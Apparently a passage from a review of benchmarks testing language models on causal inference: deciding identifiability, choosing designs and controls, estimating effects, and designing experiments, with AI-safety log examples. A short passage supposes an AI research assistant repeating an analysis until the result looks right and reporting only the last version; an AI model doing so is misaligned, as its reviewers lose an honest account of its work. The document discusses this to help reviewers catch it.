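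Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better without such training. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka, 2025) tested two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. When a single prompt laid out a standard procedure for recovering causal graphs, both clearly beat conventional models such as the GPT-4 series. Kadziolka then split the procedure into four prompts, in which the model finds which variables have an arrow between them, finds the colliders, works out the direction of the remaining arrows, and judges the proposed relation. This nearly tripled the F1 of the conventional models. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extends the questions to much larger graphs, but its simple prompting comparison uses GPT-4, so it does not show how current models would do.

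### Deciding whether the data can answer the question

Tests of more recent models look more like real data analysis. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are earlier versions of the current leading models. For each item, they generated a hidden causal model, drew a table of data from it, and had a language model write a story describing its causal links. The tested models could run code on the table. On some items, the correct response was to decline to answer, because even unlimited data of that kind would not determine the effect.

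All twelve models could read a causal graph from a story, recovering it exactly in 606 of 612 attempts. They differed much more in judging which conclusions the graph supported.

In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. A larger subsidy and permeable soil both make irrigation more likely, but nobody has measured the soil's permeability. Irrigation increases soil erosion, while permeable soil reduces it. The task is to identify which measured variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion, and "not identifiable" is one possible answer.

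That is the correct answer here. Soil permeability is an unmeasured confounder, so nobody can adjust for it. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning a factor that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. At best, an analyst can use it to estimate the effect on farms whose decision to irrigate depended on the subsidy. The effect could be quite different on farms that would have irrigated without it or would not have irrigated even with it. The average effect over all farms therefore remains unknown unless the analyst adds an assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every farm. The most common reasoning error Leban and colleagues found was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually because an instrument was available.

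The table shows how often five of the models got this judgement wrong. Each percentage is a share of the cases in which the model declined or should have declined.

| Model | Realistic exam: answered but should have declined | Realistic exam: declined but should have answered | Hard exam: answered but should have declined | Hard exam: declined but should have answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
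| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.9% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.0% | 3.9% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.7% | 3.7% | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.8% | 5.7% | 10.5% | 16.8% |

The realistic exam had only about 16 such cases in each run, so its percentages are rough. Claude Fable 5.1 also lost marks there because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some items. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues screened out stories that triggered the filter, which makes that exam the fairer comparison for this model.

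GPT-6 Astra's results show that a model can make this judgement very reliably. However, the instructions for each item gave it the option to decline. Someone who asks an assistant how much a safety reminder reduced cheating implies that there is an answer, and models may be less likely to decline such a question.

### Choosing a research design

When the data can answer the question, the analyst needs an identification strategy, a research design that isolates the causal effect under stated assumptions. The table describes five common designs and gives a hypothetical example of applying each to an AI system's records.

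| Design | What it compares | Main assumption | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Groups formed by chance | Chance alone decided who got the treatment | A coin toss decided which runs got a safety reminder |
| Adjustment for measured confounders | Treated and untreated cases with the same values of the confounders | No important confounder is missing | Engineers added the reminder to hard tasks and recorded the difficulty |
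| Instrumental variable | Groups that differ in how strongly something pushed them towards the treatment | The push affects the outcome only through the treatment | A random half of users got an invitation to turn on a safety mode |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cutoff | Nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff | Software sends every task with a risk score above 0.8 to a monitor |
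| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in a treated and an untreated group | Without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount | One team adopted the reminder in March and another never did |

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested whether a model could choose among these designs and fill in the details. It used 174 questions, with real data sets, from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. GPT-5.3 received each question with the data and a description of the variables, and could run Python code. The model chose the right general design for 81.0% of the questions but got every required detail right for only 37.9%.

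The required details include the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and the estimand. Each design also requires its own details, such as the instrument, the cutoff, or the variables that record time and group. These details matter, for example, in the benchmark question of how much voting in a November 2007 local election affected whether people voted in a January 2008 primary. Comparing November voters with non-voters would greatly overestimate the effect, because some people vote in nearly every election.

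But a mail campaign had randomly chosen which households to encourage to vote in November. The mailing is therefore the instrument, voting in November the treatment, and voting in January the outcome. The estimand is the average effect among people whose November turnout the mailing changed, because the mailing provides no evidence about how voting affects people who would have voted anyway.

The estimate is the mailing's effect on January voting divided by its effect on November voting. In an invented example, the mailing raised November turnout from 30% to 35% and January turnout from 40% to 41%. If the extra January votes came only from people whom the mailing had brought out in November, then 5 extra November voters per hundred produced 1 extra January voter. The estimated effect of voting in November is 1 / 5, or 20 percentage points. An assistant that correctly chose "instrumental variable"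 but named the mailing as the treatment would report an effect of 1 point, which is the effect of the mailing on January turnout, not the effect of voting in November.

GPT-5.3 sometimes failed to name an instrument. In a study of how having sisters affects men's views on gender roles, the original researchers used the sex of the next-younger sibling as the instrument because it is close to random. The model identified the treatment and outcome correctly but planned to adjust for measured confounders instead.

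Of the 33 questions on which the model chose the wrong design, 24 came from a single group of textbook exercises about home visits to infants. Without those exercises, the model chose the right design for 141 of 150 questions, or 94%. The study description in the exercises listed 25 characteristics of the children and their families to adjust for and did not say that the visits were assigned at random, but the model treated the study as a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. The same misreading would be easy to make in an AI log with a column called "assigned model".

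The 37.9% figure may also understate the model's performance. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, the model applied the wrong technical label to the effect at the cutoff, which doesn't necessarily change its estimate. But even if those 28 answers had no other errors, counting them as correct would raise the share of complete specifications to only 54%.

A second benchmark, *CauSciBench*, found a similar weakness. The 2026 conference paper by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues evaluated seven models on more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and synthetic data. Models did worse on the published studies, which have more variables, messier records and more complex designs. GPT-5-mini's F1 score for choosing the method averaged about 82 on both textbook and synthetic questions but 54 on published studies. OpenAI's o3 scored 65 on the published studies and GPT-4o-mini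 scored 18. GPT-5-mini did better on these studies when simply asked the question than when told to reason step by step or to write a program.

The models often defaulted to ordinary regression, which fits a line relating the outcome to the other variables. One question, based on a well-known study of young American men, is about how education affects earnings. People who stay in school longer may differ in ability or family background, so a regression of wages on schooling mixes those differences with the effect of schooling. The study instead used the presence of a four-year college in a man's county as an instrument, and estimated that each extra year of education raised wages by about 14% (0.132 in log wages). An assistant that defaults to regression will also produce an estimate here, with no sign that it failed to separate the effect of schooling from those other differences.

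### Choosing what to adjust for

Models usually identify the treatment and outcome correctly, but they are much worse at choosing control variables. Acharya and colleagues report this breakdown for four OpenAI models on the published studies in CauSciBench. The models identified the outcome correctly in 93% to 95% of cases and the treatment in 78% to 84%, but the controls in only 49% to 55%.

In Sawarni and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.3 left out necessary controls in 42 of its 108 incomplete specifications and included a harmful control, such as a variable the treatment had affected, in 10. For example, on two questions about how gender quotas in parliament affect public spending on health, the model adjusted for nothing, although the reference analysis adjusted for five earlier characteristics of each country, including its trade and the foreign aid it received. The model did avoid adjusting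 for a mediator, the rise in women's representation that the quotas caused. A reviewer would have found more errors in this benchmark by looking for missing controls than for harmful ones.

Hints in the question make a large difference. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 75 questions and 75 synthetic data sets. It covers confounding and selection bias, the difference between experiments and observation, counterfactuals, mediation, the direction of causation, and whether a result carries over to other populations. Each problem comes in five levels of difficulty. In the easiest version of the Simpson's paradox problem, the model is given the name of the confounder, told to adjust for it and asked whether the paradox is present. In the hardest, it is asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

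Du and colleagues tested ten models in two ways. In one, the model read the raw data and answered directly. In the other, it wrote code to analyse the data and then interpreted the output. GPT-4o marked the answers out of 100 against a detailed scoring guide, and its marks were close to those of three statistics PhD students on a sample of 150 answers.

| Model | Answering directly | Running code | Running code, easiest version | Running code, hardest version |
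|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 56.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 57.8 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 46.0 | 21.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 39.7 | 18.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 2.7 |

Code helped the stronger models because they could reason about summary statistics instead of hundreds of raw rows. Mistral 7B did worse with code because much of its code failed to run. The benefit also depended on the problem. Code can calculate an adjusted rate, but it can't determine the direction of causation. Running code raised o4-mini's score on confounding and selection bias from 41.4 to 62.0, but its score on finding the direction and structure of causation fell from 37.0 to 26.7.

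All ten models are much older than current ones, so their scores are out of date. The drop in scores from the easy to the hard versions is still concerning, because people who ask an assistant to analyse a log rarely know which confounder to mention.

Models are sometimes less biased than people in this kind of reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four models on problems about colliders, which are effects with more than one cause. For example, if two unrelated faults can each crash a program, the crash is a collider. If nobody has checked whether the program crashed, learning that one fault is present should not change anyone's estimate of the other. People tend to raise their estimate anyway, as if things in the same causal system go together. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude,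 showed less of this associative bias than the people did. A human reviewer can therefore introduce an error that the assistant had avoided. But the problems stated which factors were causes and which was the effect, whereas an assistant reading a log first has to notice that a variable is a collider.

### Estimating the effect

The calculation is usually easier than the reasoning behind the design. Sawarni and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's estimates had a median error of 13.5% and that 83.3% of them fell inside the reference analysis's 95% confidence interval. The model and the reference analysis found statistically significant effects in opposite directions on only two of the 174 questions. The median error rose to 50.1% on questions that required an instrumental variable.

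These results also show that a plausible number is weak evidence of a sound analysis. On questions that called for adjusting for measured confounders, the model's median error was 4.0%, even though it chose the right design for only 40% of them. Its mistakes happened to change the estimates little in those data sets, but in another data set they could reverse the sign of the effect, as in the invented example of the safety reminder.

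Models also tend to overstate their precision. Leban and colleagues asked for 95% intervals, which should contain the true effect 95% of the time. The models' intervals contained it less often than that on both exams. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred near the true value but was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra was the best at deciding what the data could support on the hard exam, but it came fourth overall, largely because of its intervals.

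Noisy measurements caused much of the difficulty. In many items, the models were given several noisy stand-ins for an important variable, and its true value for only a small sample of rows. As the noise increased and the sample shrank, GPT-6 Astra's median error rose from 0.06 to 0.33, Claude Fable 5.1's from 0.03 to 0.21 and GPT-5.5's from 0.12 to 1.61. The error is the distance from the true effect divided by one plus the size of that effect. The models' decisions about whether an effect was identifiable worsened much less.

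Safety researchers often have many automated scores but few human ratings. For example, an AI judge might score 10,000 answers for honesty while people rate only 400 of them. An AI research assistant can use those 400 to estimate how the judge's scores relate to human ratings, then predict the ratings for the other 9,600. If it then treats the predictions as real ratings, it ignores their uncertainty, and its confidence interval will be too narrow.

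It might instead discard the judge's scores and analyse only the 400 rated answers, but that can also fail. Leban and colleagues chose the rows with true values to cover the whole range of each variable, which made the variables look less related than they were. When the outcome was one of these variables, a regression on those rows alone was biased towards finding no effect. The same could happen if researchers deliberately choose unusual answers for human rating.

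### Checking the result

A check can catch some of these errors before anyone acts on the estimate. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that uses a decision tree to choose a method, tests the method's assumptions against the data, and switches to another method if they fail. But with the random mailing as an instrument, such tests can show whether it changed November turnout, but usually not whether it also affected January turnout in some other way, such as by making people more interested in politics.

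Models have also failed at checks that require only ordinary statistics. Du and colleagues gave several models real data on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether they showed bias in favour of male applicants. Every model got it wrong. Some attributed the differences in success rates directly to gender, and others suggested Simpson's paradox, which did not apply because women were not applying disproportionately to the more competitive fields. After a correction for testing many fields at once, there was no statistical evidence of bias in any of them, and chance could easily have produced the differences that the models explained causally.

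Rerunning the whole analysis from the start is an easy way to check the assistant. Leban and colleagues ran every item three times. On the hard exam items that were marked simply right or wrong, GPT-5.5 was right at least once on 90.7% but right all three times on only 63.9%. The figures were 94.8% and 86.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and 90.7% and 81.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. When runs disagree, a reviewer knows that something needs attention, but runs that agree may still share the same mistake. Even GPT-6 Astra failed about 5% of these items all three times.

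The reviewer also needs to see every run to check whether the assistant did a specification search, meaning that it repeated the analysis until the result looked right and then reported only the last version.

### Do models reason or recite?

Some researchers argue that models appear to reason about causes but mostly repeat causal facts from their training data. A model that has read thousands of times that smoking causes lung cancer can give that answer without looking at the data. On this view, good benchmark scores would not show that an assistant can answer a new causal question in AI safety.

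*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found that models had memorised popular test sets of causal graphs. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, did steadily worse as the test texts became more recent and so less likely to be in their training data. *Do LLMs Have the Generalization Ability in Conducting Causal Inference?* (2024) used random graphs with invented names and concluded that the five models it tested could not do causal inference well on their own in new areas of research.

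Du and colleagues showed that a language model can base a causal conclusion on a variable's name instead of the data. They created data in which a drink sometimes improved people's health and sometimes harmed it, and named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful every time, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, under either name. None of the three based its conclusion on the data, so each was right in exactly half of the cases.

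Newer models seem less dependent on familiar content. The stories in CausalDS are synthetic, and Leban and colleagues found that results were stable when they changed only a problem's story and variable names. But the stories describe the causal arrows, so this result does not show that a model can work out the arrows in an unfamiliar system without help.

The main reply to the objection is that causal inference needs knowledge from outside the data, so the safety-reminder table alone could not show whether the reminder helped. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) state the general theorem that, without causal assumptions, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. An epidemiologist who adjusts for age because older people are more often ill is also relying on what she has learned. The paper on memorised graphs accepts this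 point and recommends combining models' world knowledge with statistical methods.

The same theorem also counts against using a model's knowledge in place of data, because causal assumptions do not determine an effect unless the analyst also knows how the variables are distributed. Plečko and colleagues compared models' answers with ten large American data sets on subjects such as health, income and crime, and found that the answers reflected these distributions poorly. An assistant may correctly state that age affects the risk of diabetes and still be badly wrong about how common diabetes is among 45-year-old women.

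An assistant should put its background knowledge in the causal graph, where others can challenge it, and estimate the size of the effect from the data. Knowledge about AI systems needs particular care because it goes out of date quickly. For example, an assistant's claim that safety reminders reduce cheating may come from studies of models that nobody uses any more.

A reviewer can test for recitation by renaming the treatment. In the reminder example, the reviewer could give the assistant the same data and the same account of how tasks got the treatment, but call the treatment "prompt B" instead of "safety reminder". If the conclusion changes, the assistant was relying on something that the word "safety" suggested, and the reviewer should ask it to state that assumption. The names of possible confounders should stay the same, because the assistant needs to know what those variables mean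 to decide whether to adjust for them.

### What a reviewer should ask for in writing

Many of the errors described here don't show in a final estimate. If the assistant has to write down its specification, a reviewer can spot within seconds that a control is missing or that the assistant assumed a randomisation that never happened. The table lists what a reviewer should require before accepting an estimate from observational data. The right-hand column gives the answers for the version of the safety-reminder example in which engineers switched the reminder on for tasks that looked hard.

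| What the assistant should write | Example |
|---|---|
| The estimand, including the cases it covers | The cheating rate if all 2,000 tasks had the reminder, minus the rate if none had it |
| How cases came to get the treatment, and the source for this | Engineers switched the reminder on when a task looked hard, according to the deployment notes. The notes do not mention random assignment. |
| The design and the assumption it depends on | Adjustment for difficulty, assuming that nothing else affected both the use of the reminder and cheating |
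| What would make that assumption false | Engineers also favoured the reminder for an older, less reliable version of the agent |
| Every control, when somebody recorded it, and why it is there | Difficulty, which the engineers recorded before each run. It influenced the use of the reminder and affects cheating. |
| Variables deliberately left out, and why | The number of tests the agent ran, because the reminder may have changed it |
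| The estimate, with an interval that includes measurement error | A reduction of 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11. This covers chance only and assumes that staff identified cheating correctly. |
| Every analysis the assistant ran, including those it discarded | The unadjusted comparison, which showed more cheating with the reminder, and three independent repeats of the adjusted analysis |
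| The conditions under which it would decline to answer | Nobody can establish why some tasks got the reminder |

The reviewer should first check the assistant's account of how cases got the treatment against its source, because every later entry depends on it. If the assistant cites deployment notes, a person should open them. If the assistant has no source, it has guessed, and the reviewer should return the report and ask it either to find out how cases got the treatment or to state that the data cannot answer the question.

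## Choosing experiments that can identify a cause

When existing data cannot answer a causal question, an AI research assistant may be able to run an experiment instead. Randomising the treatment deals with confounders, but the experiment can still measure the wrong effect or produce a result that every candidate explanation predicts.

### What a good experiment has to do

Suppose that raising X by one unit raises M by 2, that raising M by one unit raises Y by 3, and that X affects Y in no other way. The causal graph is the chain X → M → Y. If an experimenter raises X by one and intervenes on nothing else, Y rises by 2 × 3 = 6, which is the total effect of X on Y. If she raises X by one while holding M fixed, Y doesn't change, so the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through any other factor in the graph, is 0.

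Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on the decision. The total effect shows what will happen if somebody raises X in the current system. The direct effect shows whether X would still matter if somebody held M fixed. For example, a safety reminder that reduces cheating only because it makes a coding agent run more tests would not reduce cheating in a product whose software already runs every test.

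In a linear system like this one, we find the total effect of X on Y by multiplying the effects along each route from X to Y, then adding the results for all routes. Effects along different routes can cancel each other out. If X also had a direct effect of −6 on Y, the total would be 6 − 6 = 0, and an experimenter who varied only X would wrongly conclude that X had no influence on Y.

An experimenter measuring the total effect of X on Y has to leave everything downstream of X free to change. If she wants the direct effect instead, she has to hold fixed the factors that lie between X and Y. She often doesn't know which factors those are, so it is safest to fix every other candidate cause. She should set their values rather than pick out runs in which a factor M happened to be equal, because M may be a collider, affected by both X and an unmeasured factor.

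The experiment also has to be large enough. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, use a standard rule for the number of cases in each of two groups:

n = 16σ² / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the outcome within a group and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. In the invented example of the safety reminder, the adjusted cheating rates were 16% and 22%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which averages about 0.153 for these rates, so n = 16 × 0.153 / 0.06², or about 680 runs per group. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many.

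Finally, the possible explanations must predict different results for the experiment. As Deb, Shah and Krishnan explain in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), observations alone may not show which way some arrows in a causal graph point, so somebody has to intervene to find out. For example, the three graphs below all produce the same pattern of correlations.

| Explanation | If somebody sets X | If somebody sets M |
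|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | M and Y change | Only Y changes |
| Y → M → X | Neither M nor Y changes | Only X changes |
| X ← M → Y | Neither M nor Y changes | X and Y change |

Setting M separates all three explanations, whereas setting X can fail to separate two of them. For decades, statisticians have studied how to choose the most informative experiment; *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by Lindley. Researchers are now training models to make this choice. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes a small language model that proposes four interventions at a time and learns to prefer the kind that earned the highest reward over the kind that earned the lowest.

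### Repairing a failing system with fifteen experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can choose experiments in a system they have never seen. Each agent received a report on a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. It had about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. In each experiment, it could either measure 400 units as they were running or set any combination of controls on 400 fresh ones.

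In one greenhouse, the plants get 12.1 irrigation pulses a day, but the best rate is 25.6. The shortfall causes a nutrient problem that nobody can measure directly, and this problem damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. Chen and colleagues assigned these roles at random, so an agent can't find the cause from what it knows about greenhouses.

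An answer had to pass two tests to be accepted. The recommended fix had to achieve at least 90% of the improvement from the best known fix. The agent also had to give a mostly correct causal account. This meant naming a signal that tracks the hidden cause, listing the signals that are merely confounded with the outcome, and stating whether each effective control helps or harms.

GPT-6 Astra passed both tests in 43% of the 54 worlds used to compare models, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. These are averages over three runs, and results varied a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 43%, 22% and 31% on the same worlds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. Yet Gemini was among the best models on a companion test in which the question already named the comparison or decision to investigate.

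The share of worlds in which an agent found a working fix, with or without a correct account, depended heavily on the causal structure.

| What makes the world difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal correlates with output only through a confounder | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The records leave out some cases | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
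| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| The fix works only within a range of doses | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

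The figures for the two GPT models come from six worlds per structure, each run three times, while those for Claude Opus 5.5 come from 60. Even so, the last two rows show near-total failure. When there were two independent causes, agents rarely recommended fixes for both. In three of the subgroup worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the correct policy for each subgroup but left out the fix for the other cause. An agent investigating a safety failure could make the same mistake if it found one real cause, saw the failure become rarer, and stopped.

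An agent that changes one factor at a time may discard two controls that work mainly in combination, because each does little alone. A factorial experiment can reveal their combined effect because it tests each control alone, both together, and neither.

Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got. The table shows the share of worlds in which selected models reached each step in their first run.

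| Model | Tested an effective control on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also gave a correct account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

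The GPT-6 models nearly always tested the right control but often missed the dose or the second control that the fix required. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, either by never testing an effective control in isolation or by testing it only in the wrong direction. Agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal account, because finding a fix takes less knowledge than explaining it. In the greenhouse, an agent can find the right irrigation rate by trying several values and keeping the best. It does not need to learn that leaf damage tracks the hidden problem or that soil moisture is irrelevant, and running more experiments to find out would not raise the yield. A reviewer should therefore treat "this fix works" and "this is why" as separate claims. A wrong explanation does harm only when somebody relies on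 it in a system where the fix was never tested.

A simple program with no language model found fixes almost as often as the best agent. It takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of one or two of them. It fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540 worlds, it fixed 52.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. The program uses correlation only to decide what to test first and bases its conclusions on the experiments. But it gave poor causal accounts and fixed none of the worlds in the last two rows of the structure table.

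The comparison slightly favours the program because it kept all its data in memory, while agents saw only the latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to reload earlier data. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the full history at every turn, it fixed 65% of the worlds, up from 50% in its first run, and passed both tests in 56%, up from 41%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not clearly improve. Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate from 17% to 30%.

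### Finding direct causes on a budget

Causal Discovery Bench, from November 2026, examines the experiments more closely. Each agent has to find which randomly named factors directly affect an outcome and by how much. The agent pays for every observation and more for every case in an experiment. For each experiment, it chooses which factors to set, the two sets of values to compare, and the number of cases. Liu and colleagues ran 13 models through 6,727 episodes. The effects on the outcome were linear in 3,802 episodes and nonlinear in the rest.

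In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not choose the experiments but received a finished set of data for each of 15 systems. It named exactly the right direct causes in 14 systems when each experiment had varied one factor and held all the other candidates fixed, but in only 9 when the other factors had been left free. The data from the second kind of experiment were accurate, but they showed total effects, as in the chain where varying X alone moves Y by 6. The model could have obtained further data to separate direct effects from total ones.

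Agents that had to design their own experiments did much worse. Liu and colleagues traced each wrong answer to the first step that had failed, and found that 94.4% of these errors in linear episodes and 84.5% in nonlinear episodes arose in experimental design. In most of the linear design failures, the agent had run no experiment on the factor. In others, it had let the remaining factors vary or used too few cases.

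This attribution needs two qualifications. First, it counts only evidence from experiments. Agents had often also collected plain observations, and because every relevant factor in these systems is measured, a regression on those observations can identify the direct causes. When Liu and colleagues ran that regression themselves and counted its results as evidence the agents had, the share of errors attributed to design fell from 94.0% to 31.3% (the starting figure is slightly lower here because some episodes had no stored observations). In 65.0% of the errors, the agent was then classified as having the evidence but drawing no answer from it. Many of the failures could equally be called failures of analysis.

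The linear errors come mostly from one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 errors. GPT-5.6 Terra had the next highest count, at 134. On a set of 15 systems, GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and named exactly the right causes every time.

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the weaker agents without changing the model. A budget 125 times larger raised the share of linear systems the agent got exactly right from 17% to 78%, mainly by letting it test more factors. Even with the largest budget, the agent ran a controlled experiment, one that held the other factors fixed, in only 15% of episodes. Errors from never testing a factor disappeared, and most of the few remaining errors came from testing a factor while the others varied. When effects were nonlinear, however, a larger budget raised the median number of controlled experiments per episode from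 4 to 14.

Giving an agent four basic statistical tools helped more than giving it a larger budget. An agent with the tools and the smallest budget outperformed one with no tools and 125 times the budget, because it could analyse cheap observations instead of buying experiments. Relying on observations in this way is safe only when there are no hidden confounders. More advanced tools for checking causal graphs made no difference.

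Limiting the number of cases an agent could buy at once raised exact recovery from 21% to 64%. The best limit was close to the number of cases needed for a single test, so it effectively set the agent's sample size.

Giving agents a written five-step procedure also changed how they worked. In the version for nonlinear effects, the agent first takes some observations, then tests each candidate while holding all the others fixed. It tries at least four doses of each factor that passes this test. It then uses the remaining budget where it will most reduce uncertainty, and stops once the direct causes and the shape of their effects are clear. With a similar procedure in the linear systems, three models that had previously run no controlled experiments ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode. They named exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Two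 other models that ran controlled experiments without instruction reached only 60% and 53%. An agent must hold the other factors fixed to measure a direct effect by experiment, but it can still choose too few cases or misread the result.

### Agents that learn by intervening

An agent that chooses its own interventions can learn things that it would not learn from observation. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated laboratory where the properties of a crystal affect one another. The agent studies one crystal and must predict the frequency of another that obeys the same hidden rules. In systems of six properties, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, but it scored only 0.47 out of 1 for identifying which properties affect which. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell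 to 80%, but its score for identifying the causal links rose to 0.80.

Good predictions are weak evidence that an agent has found the mechanism. *Model Discovery Agent* states that, for its own system, a finite set of held-out tests does not establish causal identification.

Agents in CausaLab often stopped too soon. In systems of four or five properties, they left about half of their interventions unused, whether they succeeded or failed. Failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted data the agent had already collected. Adding one step, in which GPT-5-mini checked its hypothesis against the data it had collected, raised its accuracy on four-property systems from 48% to 60%.

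Intervening does not always help. In the benchmark by Deb and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.1% for recovering causal arrows from observations alone and 31.7% when it could also intervene. GPT-5.4 scored 22.9% with interventions, no better than random guessing (23.6%). A standard algorithm that intervened on whichever factor had the most undirected links scored 42.7%. Statistical tools did not help the models, and led them to run more tests, intervene less and leave out more arrows. Each causal system in the benchmark supplied only 15 to 50 observations, which may be too few for such tests to be conclusive.

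An agent's choices can also reinforce a bias in its data. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone-design game in which the agent sees damage only on drones that return. A working antenna reveals a drone's position, so the drones that return mostly have broken antennas. An agent that infers that antennas need more protection will build drones that are easier to detect. The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 68.0% of its drones home, while the best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%. Removing the selection bias raised survival by 8.7 points on average for agents that chose their own trials, compared with 7.2 points for models that received all the data at once. In about a tenth of the antenna games, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna but then submitted a strong one.

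*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* makes a more ambitious claim. It gives a proof that models trained or prompted in common ways cannot reliably separate causal graphs whose descriptions are nearly identical. The proof bounds the difference between a model's scores for two competing answers by

B × κ × √(2δ),

where δ measures how different the answers look to the model, and B and κ limit the size of its weights and internal features. As δ approaches zero, so does the difference. The proof assumes that training barely changes the model's internal representations, so it does not apply to every way of training a language model.

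In the proposed method, an ordinary program makes the final decision instead of the language model. The model first proposes several causal graphs. The program then picks the question whose answer would best distinguish between them, such as whether setting A to a new value would change D. The model answers, and the program raises the probability of the graphs that predicted that answer. If two graphs start at 50% each and the program treats each answer as 90% likely to be right, one answer moves the favoured graph to 90% and a second that agrees moves it to about 99%. This method raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, on the letter puzzles of Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2.

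In this method, however, the same language model that read the correlations also answers the questions about interventions, and nobody runs an experiment. If the correlations fit both X → M → Y and X ← M → Y, the model can't determine whether setting X would change Y, and asking it several questions adds no information about the system. The program's confidence would still rise, because it treats repeated answers as independent evidence. The method also beat trained models on larger graphs, but every correct answer in that test was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The gain on Corr2Cause is evidence that breaking a hard problem into small questions helps. To learn from an intervention, an agent has to change something in the system and measure what happens.

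### What synthetic worlds leave out

All of these results come from artificial systems, because researchers need to know the true causes to grade the answers. ACED has hidden causes and filtered records but no measurement error or processes that unfold over time. In Causal Discovery Bench, the agent can observe every relevant factor. CausaLab covers three to seven factors with mostly linear effects. CausalGame includes hidden confounders, selection and measurement error, but it uses other language models to score causal understanding.

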